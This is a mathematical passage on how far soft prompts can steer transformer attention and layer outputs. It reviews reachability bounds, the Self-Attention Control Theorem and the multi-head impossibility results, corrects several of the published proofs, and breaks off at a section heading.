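This bounds the reachable set. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that a head with a given set of values can only return points in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. If $\sigma_V$ is the largest factor by which $W_V$ can lengthen a vector, no value is longer than $\sigma_V R$, so the head's output isn't either, however many vectors the prompt contains. The whole layer cannot reach any target longer than $\sum_i \|W_O^i W_V^i\| R$.

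Naim and colleagues also point out that normalisation inside the blocks does not bound the residual stream, the columns that residual connections carry from layer to layer. A very large prompt vector therefore stays very large in its own column, but other positions receive only a normalised copy of it. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* also assumes that internal vectors are bounded, and supports this by measuring their largest radius at several input lengths.

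Part of the repeated-vector argument still holds with RMSNorm. With a gain of 1, RMSNorm gives most columns a length of almost exactly $\sqrt{d}$, but the small constant that prevents division by zero lets extremely small vectors come out shorter. In exact arithmetic, a prompt vector can therefore enter the attention block with any length below $\sqrt{d}$. This means that repeating one vector in a long enough prompt still reaches every target of the form $OVp$ with $\|p\| < \sqrt{d}$, and these targets form a filled ellipsoid. Whether a prompt can reach a target between the ellipsoid and the outer limit depends on how different prompt vectors mix in each head. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of a column's entries, so the repeated vector has one fewer dimension to vary in.

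The assumption that $V$ is invertible also often fails. In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but share one key map and one value map. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) reports that the three largest of the five models it examines work this way. Because the heads in a group share a value map, the copies of $p$ have the same value in all of them, so those heads all tend to the same output. If the two heads in the numerical example shared a value map, repetition could produce $(10, 10)$ or $(-6, -6)$ in the limit, but not $(10, -6)$.

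Repeating one vector fails when heads share value maps, but different vectors can still reach the target, at least when their length is unlimited. Suppose two heads that share a value map must output 10 and −6. One vector can have the value 10 and a key that scores high with the first head's query and low with the second's. Another can have the value −6 and a key that scores low with the first query and high with the second. As the gaps between high and low scores grow, the heads' outputs tend to 10 and −6. More generally, if at least two heads share each pair of key and value maps, a vector's keys and values across all groups have at most $d$ entries in total, so for typical weights they can be chosen independently. One prompt vector per head is then enough for any target, provided the queries within each group are linearly independent.

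### The Self-Attention Control Theorem

With a limit on vector length, one can prove that particular targets are unreachable. The Self-Attention Control Theorem of Bhargava and colleagues does this for a single head, before the output map $W_O$. It uses these quantities:

- $t$ is the target at one position, and $a$ is the head's output there without a prompt.
- $a_\perp = a - \frac{a^\top t}{\|t\|^2}\, t$ is the part of $a$ at right angles to the target.
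- $k$ is the number of prompt vectors.
- $M_P$ is the greatest length allowed for a prompt vector, and $M_x$ is the greatest length among the input columns. In a model with normalisation, both are lengths after normalisation.
- $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_V$ are the largest singular values of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, the largest factors by which these matrices can lengthen a vector.
- $Z_x$ is the input's attention mass for this query (the paper writes $g_i$).
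- $\alpha = \sigma_Q \sigma_K M_P M_x$ is an upper limit on the score of any prompt vector. If $W_K$ does not already include the usual scaling factor, $\alpha$ has to be divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in a key.

The target is unreachable for every prompt of at most $k$ vectors if

$$\|a_\perp\| > k\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{Z_x}\,\sigma_V M_P .$$

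The proof compares the input's contribution with the most that a prompt could do to cancel it.

1. **Split the output.** By the mixture identity, the output is $\frac{Z_x}{Z_x + Z_P} a + \frac{Z_P}{Z_x + Z_P} b$. If it equals $t$, it has no part at right angles to $t$. The right-angled parts of the two terms must then cancel, so they have equal lengths:

$$\frac{Z_x}{Z_x + Z_P}\,\|a_\perp\| = \frac{Z_P}{Z_x + Z_P}\,\|b_\perp\| .$$

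2. **Bound the prompt's part.** Every prompt value has a length of at most $\sigma_V M_P$, and so does their average $b$, which gives $\|b_\perp\| \le \sigma_V M_P$. Every prompt score is at most $\alpha$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so $Z_P \le k e^{\alpha}$.

3. **Cancel the common denominator.** Multiplying by $Z_x + Z_P$ leaves $Z_x \|a_\perp\| = Z_P \|b_\perp\| \le k e^{\alpha} \sigma_V M_P$. Division by $Z_x$ gives $\|a_\perp\| \le k\gamma$ for every reachable target, so a target that violates this inequality is unreachable.

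Bhargava and colleagues state the theorem for the targets at all $m$ input positions together, and their notation suggests a single projection relative to the entire matrix. But the proof works for only one position at a time, because each position has its own denominator and the factor in step 3 would not cancel across positions. The test therefore requires a separate $a_\perp$ for each position, computed from that position's target.

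A real layer has several heads. If $O$ is invertible, the layer's target determines the output $u_i$ that each head must return, so the test applies to each head separately, with $u_i$ as its target. If any $u_i$ is unreachable, so is the layer's target. If $O$ is not invertible, testing the heads separately doesn't work, because errors in different heads may cancel.

### A worked example

Suppose the input has four tokens, each with score 0 for the query and value $(1, 0)$. Then $Z_x = 4$ and $a = (1, 0)$. Let $\alpha = \sigma_V = M_P = 1$. The threshold per prompt vector is $\gamma = e/4 \approx 0.68$.

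The target $(0, 0.5)$ is at right angles to $a$, so $\|a_\perp\| = 1$. This exceeds 0.68, so one prompt vector cannot produce the target. With two vectors the threshold rises to 1.36, and the theorem is inconclusive. Because $a_\perp$ depends only on the target's direction, not its length, one vector also cannot produce $(0, 0.01)$, $(0, 100)$, or any other target whose direction is more than 43 degrees from the line through $a$.

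The theorem looks only at the part of the output at right angles to the target. The same ingredients yield a sharper test if we solve the mixture identity for the average value that the prompt must supply:

$$b = t + \frac{Z_x}{Z_P}\,(t - a).$$

The target is unreachable if, for every $Z_P$ up to $k e^{\alpha}$, this vector is longer than $\sigma_V M_P$. Like the repeated-vector argument, this test follows from the mixture identity and is not part of the published theorem. It needs no extra information about the model. In the example, the longest possible value has length 1.

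| Target | Prompt vectors | $\lVert a_\perp \rVert$ | $k\gamma$ | Theorem | Length of $b$ required | Sharper test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0.5)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | Unreachable | At least 1.92 | Unreachable |
| $(0, 0.5)$ | 2 | 1 | 1.36 | No answer | At least 1.14 | Unreachable |
| $(0, 0.5)$ | 3 | 1 | 2.04 | No answer | At least 0.89 | No answer |
| $(3, 0)$ | Any number | 0 | Any | No answer | More than 3 | Unreachable |

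The target $(3, 0)$ has the same direction as the original output but three times its length. The original output has no component perpendicular to the target that a prompt would need to cancel, so the theorem can never exclude this target. Yet the target is unreachable, because every value in the example has a length of at most 1, and no average of such values has length 3. A second theorem in the paper's appendix involves length, but its condition compares the target with the output a prompt has already produced, so it cannot exclude a target in advance.

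Three vectors pass both tests for $(0, 0.5)$, but this does not prove that they can reach it. They would need scores near the maximum and values near $(-0.5, 0.75)$, and the same entries of each vector determine both its score and its value. Whether any vector can meet both requirements depends on the full matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, but the tests use only their largest singular values.

### How much the theorem can exclude

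The inequality $\|a_\perp\| \le k\gamma$ means only that the theorem does not exclude the target. The most common misreading is to take it as a sign that the target is reachable. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge the distinction, but their discussion mistakenly suggests that a larger $Z_x$, by lowering the threshold, may make targets easier to reach. A lower threshold excludes more targets, as expected, since an input with more attention mass is harder for a prompt to displace.

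The factor $e^\alpha$ severely limits the test. The original output is an average of input values, so $\|a_\perp\|$ is at most $\sigma_V M_x$. If prompt vectors may be as long as input columns, the theorem can exclude something only when

$$Z_x > k e^{\alpha}.$$

When the input tokens have scores of 0, the mass equals the number of tokens. Excluding some targets for one prompt vector then takes three tokens with $\alpha = 1$, 149 with $\alpha = 5$, and more than 22,000 with $\alpha = 10$.

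In trained models, $\alpha$ can be far larger. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) measured the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices in each layer of four models. The average over layers was 4.9 for Mistral-7B, 83.1 for GPT-2 XL, 198.4 for Llama-2-13B and 584.2 for Llama-2-70B. Mistral-7B, which has the smallest average, has columns of 4,096 entries and keys of 128 entries. If normalisation has a gain of 1, its columns have a length of about 64, and $\alpha$ is roughly $4.9 \times 64^2 / \sqrt{128} \approx 1{,}770$. The factor $e^\alpha$ then has about 770 digits. Even a gain of 0.1, which reduces $\alpha$ a hundredfold, leaves a factor of around 50 million. These figures are rough because the measurements cover whole layers and the theorem concerns single heads, but they suggest that the theorem in its published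 form would exclude almost nothing in such models.

Much of this looseness comes from assuming worst-case alignment in $\alpha$. Bhargava and colleagues note that the limit is tight when all the singular values of a matrix are equal, and loose when a few are much larger than the rest. Since the query $x$ is known, one can replace $\alpha$ with $M_P \|W_K^\top W_Q x\|$, the highest score that a vector of length $M_P$ can have for this query. The proof stays the same, and the new limit is never higher than the old one. It may be much lower if the query has only a small component along the directions that the matrices stretch most.

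No one seems to have published an evaluation of $k\gamma$ on a trained model, although Nosrati and colleagues still cite the theorem in their 2026 survey. The original paper's experiments search for prompts that make Falcon and Llama models emit given tokens, but do not compute the threshold.

Stambler and colleagues come closest to testing this on trained weights. They bound how far some free tokens can move a model's output when the other tokens are fixed. Their algorithm bounds every token's attention score, uses those bounds to find the largest share of attention the free tokens can take, and then bounds the resulting change in the logits. If this bound is less than half the gap between the two highest logits, the next token is provably the same whatever the free tokens are. They suggest using this method to prove that no prompt of a given length can make a model compute a certain function,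 with the prompt as the free tokens and the function's input as the fixed ones.

Stambler and colleagues trained a one-layer model with 512-entry embeddings on news articles and ran a version of the algorithm in which the free tokens could be rearranged but not replaced. The free text was a passage from *Hamlet* or from Hemingway, and the fixed text had up to 500 tokens. In some cases, including one where the fixed text repeated the phrase "what is it", they proved that every ordering of the passage led to the same next token. The bound hardly changed until the fixed text reached about 180 tokens, where it dropped sharply, as it did again at around 350. This shows that worst-case bounds on attention can yield proofs about real weights, though for a much smaller set of inputs than all possible soft prompts. They consider their bounds too loose to be useful for models with more layers.

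## Testing several inputs with one prompt: the limit set by the number of heads

The single-target tests cover a prompt that serves one input, but a soft prompt usually has to serve a whole dataset, whose inputs often end in the same token. For example, a template for classifying film reviews might put "Sentiment:" after every review, so the model always answers at the colon. The colon then has the same column at the first layer for every review, which limits a shared prompt in a way that making the prompt longer cannot fix.

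### What the inputs share

Suppose $n$ inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$ all end in the query token $x_0$, and each has its own target $t_j$ for the attention output at that token. By the mixture identity, each head's output with the prompt is a mixture of its output without the prompt and the average of the prompt's values. The prompt vectors' scores depend only on the prompt and the query, so that average and the prompt's attention mass are the same for all $n$ inputs.

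Let $A_j^i$ be what head $i$ contributes for input $j$ without a prompt, and let $B^i$ be the prompt's average in that head, both after the output map $W_O^i$. The layer's attention output for input $j$ is then

$$o_j = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \lambda_j^i A_j^i + \sum_{i=1}^{h} (1-\lambda_j^i)\, B^i, \qquad \lambda_j^i = \frac{Z_j^i}{Z_j^i + Z_P^i},$$

where $Z_j^i$ is the attention mass of input $j$ in head $i$.

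$B^i$ has no index $j$, so the prompt can treat the inputs differently only through the factors $\lambda_j^i$, and the inputs largely determine how these factors differ. For example, if the prompt has a mass of 4 in some head, an input with mass 4 keeps half of its output in that head, and an input with mass 1 keeps a fifth.

All this assumes that the column for $x_0$, including any information about position, is the same in every input. In models that rotate queries and keys, the distance between the prompt and the query token must also be the same, so the inputs must have equal length.

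### Two examples that defeat every prompt

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang and colleagues proved that, for a given layer with one head, they can construct two inputs, $[x_1, x_0]$ and $[x_2, x_0]$, and targets for them that no single prompt of any length can produce. They assume that $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have full rank, that the feed-forward block can produce both targets, and that without a prompt the two inputs lead to different columns before that block. The dimension $d$ must also be at least two greater than the dimension of the space spanned by the possible attention targets. If the feed-forward block is invertible, $d \ge 4$ is enough.

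The proof asks where the prompt's average $B$ would have to be. With one head, we can drop the index $i$ and solve $o_1 = t_1$ for $B$:

$$B = \frac{1}{1-\lambda_1}\, t_1 + \frac{\lambda_1}{1-\lambda_1}\,(-A_1).$$

Both coefficients are positive. So $B$ lies in the cone between the directions $t_1$ and $-A_1$, which is a flat wedge that starts at the origin but does not include it. The second example puts $B$ in the wedge between $t_2$ and $-A_2$. A prompt that works for both examples can exist only if the wedges meet, and the following construction keeps them apart:

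1. Choose $t_1$, $t_2$ and (almost) any query token $x_0$.
2. Choose two directions $c_1$ and $c_2$ at right angles to each other and to both targets.
3. Choose $x_1$ so that $A_1$ points along $c_1$. With $W_O$ absorbed into $W_V$, this works if $x_1$ has the value $\alpha c_1 - W_V x_0$ and $\alpha$ gives it the same score as $x_0$. The head then weights the two tokens equally and returns $\alpha c_1 / 2$. Choose $x_2$ for $c_2$ in the same way.
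4. Suppose that some $B$ lies in both wedges, and take its dot product with $A_1$. The first wedge makes the result negative, because $t_1$ contributes nothing and $-A_1$ contributes a negative amount. The second wedge makes it zero, because $t_2$ and $A_2$ are both at right angles to $A_1$. This is a contradiction.

The prompt would have to use a single average to cancel both the remainder of $A_1$ for one input and the remainder of $A_2$ for the other.

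The argument also applies when the two targets are the same, so the theorem excludes some pairs of inputs that should both produce the same output, even though this sounds like the easiest task for a prompt. It excludes them because it requires exact matches, and a prompt with a very large attention mass pushes both remainders close to zero without ever removing them.

For example, let $A_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ and $A_2 = (0,1,0,0)$, each with a mass of 4. In one task, both inputs have the target $(0,0,1,0)$, and the prompt's average is that target. In the other, the second input has the target $(0,0,0,1)$ instead, and the prompt's average is the midpoint of the two targets, $(0,0,0.5,0.5)$. The table gives the distance between output and target, which is the same for both inputs.

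| Prompt's attention mass | $\lambda$ | Error, same target | Error, different targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.091 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.0099 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| 4,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.71 |

Both tasks are impossible in the theorem's sense, but for the first task this doesn't matter in practice. The second task has an error that no amount of attention mass can remove.

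Wang and colleagues observed the second kind of failure in an experiment. They used this method to build three datasets with $d = 10$ and random targets, then trained prompts of increasing length on each, with five runs per setting. Beyond a certain length, adding more vectors no longer reduced the error. Retraining the feed-forward block or applying a LoRA update of width 2 to it brought the error almost to zero.

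*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that prompt tuning can be universal in transformers with one layer and one head. This need not conflict with the theorem of Wang and colleagues. Universality requires only approximation, and the theorem requires that the different attention outputs that the feed-forward block maps to the same result span few dimensions.

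### More than one head

Wang and colleagues state that their theorem extends directly to several heads, but they do not give the argument. The cone proof does not carry over directly, because $h$ heads provide $h$ different averages and the cancellation can be split among them. Meyer and colleagues deal with this by using $h+1$ inputs. They also drop the assumption that the value map has full rank, which real models with several heads violate. In BERT-base, for example, each head's value map has rank at most 64 in a space of 768 dimensions.

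Their lemma concerns $h+1$ inputs that share the query token. Let $E$ be the span of the vectors $A_j^i$, which are the heads' contributions for these inputs without a prompt. $E$ has at most $h(h+1)$ dimensions. If the $h+1$ targets are nonzero and orthogonal to $E$ and to one another, no prompt of any length produces all of them.

Meyer and colleagues prove this by eliminating the prompt's averages one at a time. That method divides by coefficients which they take to be nonzero without showing it, and two inputs with the same attention masses can make one of them zero. A projection leads to the same conclusion without any division:

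1. Remove from every vector its part in $E$. This deletes all the terms $A_j^i$ from the outputs and leaves the targets as they were.
2. What remains of the output for input $j$ is $\sum_i (1-\lambda_j^i)\,\tilde{B}^i$, where $\tilde{B}^i$ is what remains of $B^i$. The coefficients vary with the input, but every output combines the same $h$ vectors.
3. These $h$ vectors span at most $h$ dimensions. The targets are $h+1$ independent vectors, so at least one of them lies outside that span.

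The proof only needs the targets to remain linearly independent after the projection. Choosing targets at right angles to each other and to $E$ guarantees this, but isn't necessary. If $E$ leaves at least $h+1$ dimensions free, targets drawn at random almost always remain independent, so for given inputs, almost every choice of $h+1$ targets is unreachable.

Wang and colleagues start with the targets and build inputs that one prompt cannot steer to them, while Meyer and colleagues choose targets for given inputs. The construction with $d = 10$ satisfies the conditions of both papers, because its outputs without a prompt are at right angles to both targets. After the projection, the two outputs lie on a single line through the origin and the two targets do not, which explains why longer prompts stopped helping.

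The directions in $E$ are those in which the heads already respond to these inputs. If the heads already separate positive from negative reviews along a useful direction, for example, the targets may lie mostly in $E$, and the test then does little to rule them out. It excludes targets that assign the inputs arbitrary values in directions where the heads do not already distinguish those inputs. This fits Petrov and colleagues' account, in which prompts mostly bring out skills that a model already has.

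### Counting what the prompt can choose

Even in a layer with twelve heads, one prompt usually cannot serve two arbitrary inputs, as a count of the available numbers shows. The lemma could easily be misread as meaning that it can serve twelve. The count and the test that follows it are original derivations from the mixture identity, not published results.

Suppose each head's values have $d/h$ entries. At a query token shared by the inputs, the prompt affects a head only through its average value, which has $d/h$ entries, and its attention mass, which is a single number. Over all heads, this makes $d + h$ numbers, however long the prompt is. Targets for two inputs specify $2d$ coordinates. For BERT-base, with $d = 768$ and $h = 12$, the prompt supplies 780 numbers, while the targets specify 1,536 coordinates.

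The reachable pairs therefore form a set of at most 780 dimensions inside a 1,536-dimensional space, so almost every pair of targets is unreachable. Almost every pair is also some positive distance from anything a prompt can produce, so prompts cannot approximate it arbitrarily well. This is because the outputs are ratios of polynomials in the 780 numbers, and a set of this kind, unlike an endlessly winding curve, cannot come arbitrarily close to every point of a larger space.

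The count also yields a test for particular targets if the combined output map $O$ is invertible. In that case, the targets determine what each head must return. For one head, let these required outputs be $u_1$ and $u_2$, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the head's outputs without a prompt, and let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the inputs' masses. As in the sharper test for a single target, the prompt's average must be $b = u_j + \frac{Z_j}{Z_P}(u_j - a_j)$ for each input. Since $b$ is the same in both cases,

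$$u_1 - u_2 = \frac{1}{Z_P}\Big[ Z_2\,(u_2 - a_2) - Z_1\,(u_1 - a_1) \Big].$$

Every term here except $Z_P$ is known, so a prompt can reach both targets only if the left side is a positive multiple of the bracket.

The input from the earlier examples has $a_1 = (1,3)$ and $Z_1 = 4$. Suppose a second input has $a_2 = (0,0)$ and $Z_2 = 1$, and the required outputs are $(2,2)$ and $(3,-1)$. The left side is $(-1,3)$ and the bracket is $(3,-1) - 4\,(1,-1) = (-1,3)$, so the condition holds with $Z_P = 1$. The prompt's average is then $(6,-2)$, the same as for the single prefix vector in the earlier example. If the second required output is $(3,0)$ instead, the left side becomes $(-1,2)$ and the bracket becomes $(-1,4)$. These are not parallel, so this pair of outputs is unreachable, although each may be easy to reach alone.

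This head has only two entries, so its test is two equations with one unknown. In BERT-base, the test for each head has 64 equations with one unknown, and all twelve heads have to pass. As with a single target, passing them all does not prove that a prompt exists.

### How large the error must be

In practice a prompt only has to come close to its targets. For one head, Meyer and colleagues proved that two nonzero targets at right angles to each other and to $E$ cannot both have an error below $r/2$, where $r$ is the length of the shorter target. The proof contains a slip. It assumes that the prompt's share of the attention, $1-\lambda$, is at least as large for the second input as for the first, but the final step requires it to be no larger. Swapping the two inputs fixes this, since their numbering is arbitrary.

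They state the same $r/2$ for any number of heads but give the full proof only for one. The projection leads to a different bound. Suppose there are $h+1$ targets of length $r$, at right angles to each other and to $E$. After the projection, all the outputs lie in a subspace of at most $h$ dimensions. Such a subspace can contain at most $h r^2$ of the targets' total squared length, which is $(h+1)r^2$. The squared errors therefore add up to at least $r^2$, and the largest error is at least

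$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{h+1}}.$$

For one head this is $0.71r$, which is larger than $r/2$ and equals the value that the error in the example approached. For twelve heads it is only $0.28r$. The argument cannot give $r/2$ for more than three heads, because some $h$-dimensional subspace always passes within $r/\sqrt{h+1}$ of every target.

Adding inputs makes the bound much stronger. With $n$ such targets, the subspace still has at most $h$ dimensions, so the squared errors sum to at least $(n-h)\,r^2$. The inputs and their targets together need up to $n(h+1)$ dimensions, so BERT-base allows up to 59 inputs.

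| Inputs sharing one prompt ($d = 768$, $h = 12$) | Average squared error, as a share of $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | No bound from this argument |
| 13 | At least 8% |
| 24 | At least 50% |
| 59 | At least 80% |

Outputting zero for every input would give an average squared error of 100%, so with 59 inputs and targets of this kind, even the best possible prompt does only slightly better.

Someone with actual targets, which are unlikely to be at right angles to anything, can compute the bound as follows:

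1. Run the first layer on all $n$ inputs without a prompt and record every head's contribution $A_j^i$ at the query token.
2. Remove from each target its part in the span of these vectors.
3. Put what remains into a matrix with one column per input and compute its singular values.
4. Square all the singular values after the $h$ largest and add them up. The total squared error of any prompt is at least this sum.

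Unlike the Self-Attention Control Theorem, this calculation does not require a limit on the length of the prompt vectors and contains no factor that grows exponentially with the scores. If the sum is zero, the test is inconclusive. The sum is always zero when there are no more inputs than heads, and it is likely to be zero when there are so many inputs that their contributions fill the whole space. In the second case, one can run the test on a subset of the inputs, since a prompt that fails for the subset also fails for the full set.

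### The claim that reachable outputs form a hyperplane

Meyer and colleagues describe their one-layer result more strongly, saying that the outputs a prompt can reach are more or less a hyperplane. This description rests on their Theorem 5.7, which has problems that the lemma does not.

It asserts that the unreachable targets come from a vector space of dimension

$$\frac{(d-h^2-h)!}{(d-h^2-2h-1)!} = (d-h^2-h)(d-h^2-h-1)\cdots(d-h^2-2h).$$

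For BERT-base, this is the product of the whole numbers from 600 to 612, about $1.5 \times 10^{36}$. But a list of 13 targets with 768 coordinates each has only 9,984 coordinates, so no space of such lists can have that dimension. The formula seems to come from choosing the targets one after another. The first can be anywhere in the 612 dimensions outside $E$, the second must be at right angles to the first, which leaves 611 dimensions, and so on down to 600. The dimensions of successive choices add, so the correct total is 7,878.

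Lists of mutually orthogonal targets don't form a vector space either. If $v$ and $w$ are nonzero and orthogonal, both $(v, w)$ and $(w, v)$ are such lists, but their sum is $(v+w,\, v+w)$, whose two entries are equal and therefore not orthogonal. The theorem also refers to two inputs but $h+1$ targets, and these numbers match only when there is one head.

A corrected version does not seem to have appeared. Meyer's summary of doctoral research, *Memorization and Expressivity in Transformers* (2026), describes the paper as under review and presents its limits on memory, including the one that grows linearly with prompt length, as the central results. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* cites the paper for those limits and for its method of counting distinguishable outputs.

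In one respect, the lemma supports a stronger result than the theorem. For any $h+1$ inputs that share a query token, almost all lists of $h+1$ targets are unreachable, not only the orthogonal ones, as long as $E$ leaves enough room. The word "hyperplane" is misleading because a hyperplane is flat and has one dimension fewer than the space around it, while the reachable pairs in BERT-base form a curved set with at least 756 fewer.

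### Which models leave enough room

The lemma requires $d - h^2 - 2h > 0$ because $E$ may take up $h(h+1)$ dimensions and the targets need $h+1$ more, so $d$ must be at least $(h+1)^2$. If the heads split the $d$ dimensions evenly, with $s = d/h$ entries each, the condition becomes $h < s - 2$. A model with 64 entries per head can have up to 61 heads, and one with 128 up to 125.

The table applies this to the published dimensions of six models. It also compares the numbers that a prompt can set with the coordinates of two targets.

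| Model | $d$ | Heads | $d-h^2-2h$ | Condition | Numbers the prompt can choose | Coordinates of two targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 12 | 600 | Holds | 780 | 1,536 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 25 | 925 | Holds | 1,625 | 3,200 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8,192 | 64 | 3,968 | Holds | 8,256 | 16,384 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 2,880 | Holds | 12,384 | 24,576 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 128 | −256 | Fails | 16,512 | 32,768 |
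| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 128 | −9,472 | Fails | 16,512 | 14,336 |

When the condition fails, the lemma cannot rule out any targets, because the outputs without a prompt may already span the whole space. The targets may still be unreachable, and in Llama 3.1 405B the count still rules out almost every pair of them. If the output map is invertible, the one-head version of the lemma also applies to each head separately and needs only four entries per head.

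DeepSeek-V3 is different because its 128 heads have 128 value entries each, for a total of 16,384, which is more than twice $d$. Its output map therefore cannot be invertible, and errors in different heads can cancel. Two targets prescribe fewer coordinates than the prompt can choose, so the count does not rule them out. Three targets prescribe 21,504 coordinates, which is more than the prompt can choose. A layer with many wide heads can give a shared prompt more freedom, but the count does not show whether prompts can use it.

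### Inputs that end in different tokens

All these limits depend on the inputs having the same query. If their last tokens differ, the prompt's average in a head can differ too.

In the earlier example, one prompt had to produce both $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$, and could not get the larger error below 0.71. Suppose the two inputs now end in different tokens, and the prompt has two vectors with these targets as their values. The query from the first input's last token gives the two vectors scores of 8 and 0, and the query from the second's gives them 0 and 8. The prompt's average is then almost exactly $(0,0,1,0)$ for the first input and $(0,0,0,1)$ for the second. With input masses of 4, both errors are about 0.002.

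With several inputs, the number of prompt vectors matters. Wang and colleagues proved that for any one-layer transformer with one head and any $n < d$, there is a dataset of $n$ examples with different last tokens that requires at least $n$ prompt vectors. They choose the examples so that the prompt must supply $n$ linearly independent averages. Every average is a combination of the prompt's values, so fewer than $n$ vectors cannot supply them. With $h$ heads, each vector provides a value in every head, so the same reasoning would guarantee only that the prompt needs at least $n/h$ vectors.

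Wang and colleagues compare this with LoRA, which can memorise $n$ examples with about $(4n+1)d$ parameters if the feed-forward block has at least $n$ hidden units. For 100 examples and $d = 768$, a prompt may need at least 76,800 numbers, and about 308,000 are enough for LoRA. This does not prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters, because the prompt figure is a minimum and the LoRA figure is an amount that suffices. Wang and colleagues say only that their bound may partly explain why prompts do worse in practice.

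A prompt does not always need one vector per example. *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* (Wang and Lin, 2025) shows that a transformer of constant size can memorise a finite dataset exactly with a prompt whose length grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples. A very large dataset therefore needs far fewer vectors than it has examples.

Inputs that end in the same token can also get different averages, but only after the first layer. By then, the shared token has attended to the rest of each input, so its column usually differs between inputs. The second layer computes its queries from these columns, so the same prefix can produce a different average for each input.

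## Carrying the test through the feed-forward block and further layers

The tests so far concern the attention output at the query token. The layer then adds the token's own column $x_0$ to this output and passes the sum through the feed-forward block. If the block sends two different columns to the same output, a prompt may reach a layer target through an untested attention output. If the block always sends different columns to different outputs, every limit on attention outputs also limits layer outputs.

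### Inverting the feed-forward block

The block computes $\mathrm{MLP}(z) = z + f(z)$ with $f(z) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$. Let $c = \|W_1\|\cdot\|W_2\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is a matrix's largest singular value. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, proved that a block of the form $z + f(z)$ is invertible if $f$ is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks all distances by at least some fixed factor. Wang and colleagues apply this to the feed-forward block, where $c < 1$ makes $f$ a contraction. The proof finds the input $z$ that belongs to a given output $y$:

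1. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so $\|f(z) - f(z')\| \le c\,\|z - z'\|$.
2. Start at $z^0 = y$ and repeat $z^{n+1} = y - f(z^n)$. Each step is at most $c$ times as long as the one before, so the sequence converges. Its limit satisfies $z = y - f(z)$, which means that $z + f(z) = y$.
3. If $z$ and $z'$ both led to $y$, then $\|z - z'\| = \|f(z) - f(z')\| \le c\,\|z - z'\|$. With $c < 1$ this forces $z = z'$.

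After $n$ steps, the remaining error is at most $\frac{c^n}{1-c}\|z^1 - z^0\|$. Reducing this bound to a millionth of the first step takes 21 steps with $c = 0.5$ and 153 with $c = 0.9$.

In one dimension, let $W_1 = 1$, $W_2 = -0.5$ and both biases be zero. The block leaves negative numbers alone and halves positive ones. To invert the output 1, the iteration goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 towards 2, which is correct. Other values of $W_2$ show what can happen when $c$ is not below 1:

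| $W_2$ | $c$ | Output for positive $z$ | Invertible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5z$ | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | $3z$ | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | No, all positive inputs merge |
| −2 | 2 | $-z$ | No, $z$ and $-z$ merge |

The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. We only need $f$ to be unable to cancel a difference between two columns, and $c < 1$ ensures this by making $f$ too weak.

The same inequality limits how close together the block can bring two columns. Since $f$ can cancel at most a fraction $c$ of their difference,

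$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(z) - \mathrm{MLP}(z')\| \ge (1-c)\,\|z - z'\| .$$

The inverse therefore stretches distances by a factor of at most $1/(1-c)$. The example with $c = 0.5$ reaches this limit, because its inverse doubles positive numbers.

### From attention outputs to layer outputs

When $c < 1$, a prompt can produce the layer output $y$ at the query token exactly when it can produce the attention output

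$$t = \mathrm{MLP}^{-1}(y) - x_0 .$$

To test a layer target $y$, one runs the iteration on $y$, subtracts $x_0$ from the result to get $t$, and applies the earlier tests to $t$. With several inputs, one converts every target this way before examining the span of the heads' outputs.

Lower bounds on the error also carry over. If every prompt misses $t$ by at least $e$, every prompt misses $y$ by at least $(1-c)\,e$. In the earlier example with two orthogonal targets of length 1, no single prompt could get the larger of the two attention errors below 0.71. With $c = 0.5$, the larger layer error is at least 0.35. With $c = 0.99$, the bound drops to 0.007, so when $c$ is just below 1, the exact result still holds but the approximate one is nearly useless.

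Meyer and colleagues use this step to turn their attention error of $r/2$ into a layer error of $(1-c)\,r/2$. Their Theorem 5.8 needs two corrections as printed. It compares this number with the length of the output, but should compare it with the distance between output and target. It also defines $r$ as the length of the shorter layer target, but the proof needs the length of the shorter attention target $t$. These two lengths can be very different. Suppose $x_0$ has length 100, both attention targets have length 1, and $f$ is zero, so the layer targets have a length of about 100. The printed definition would guarantee an error of about 50, but a prompt of many zero vectors pushes the attention output towards zero, which leaves an error of about 1 for each input.

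The projection argument gave a lower bound of $r/\sqrt{h+1}$ on the largest attention error for $h$ heads, and this bound becomes $(1-c)\,r/\sqrt{h+1}$ after the block. The bound from singular values is multiplied by $(1-c)^2$ because it sums squared errors.

### Whether trained models meet the condition

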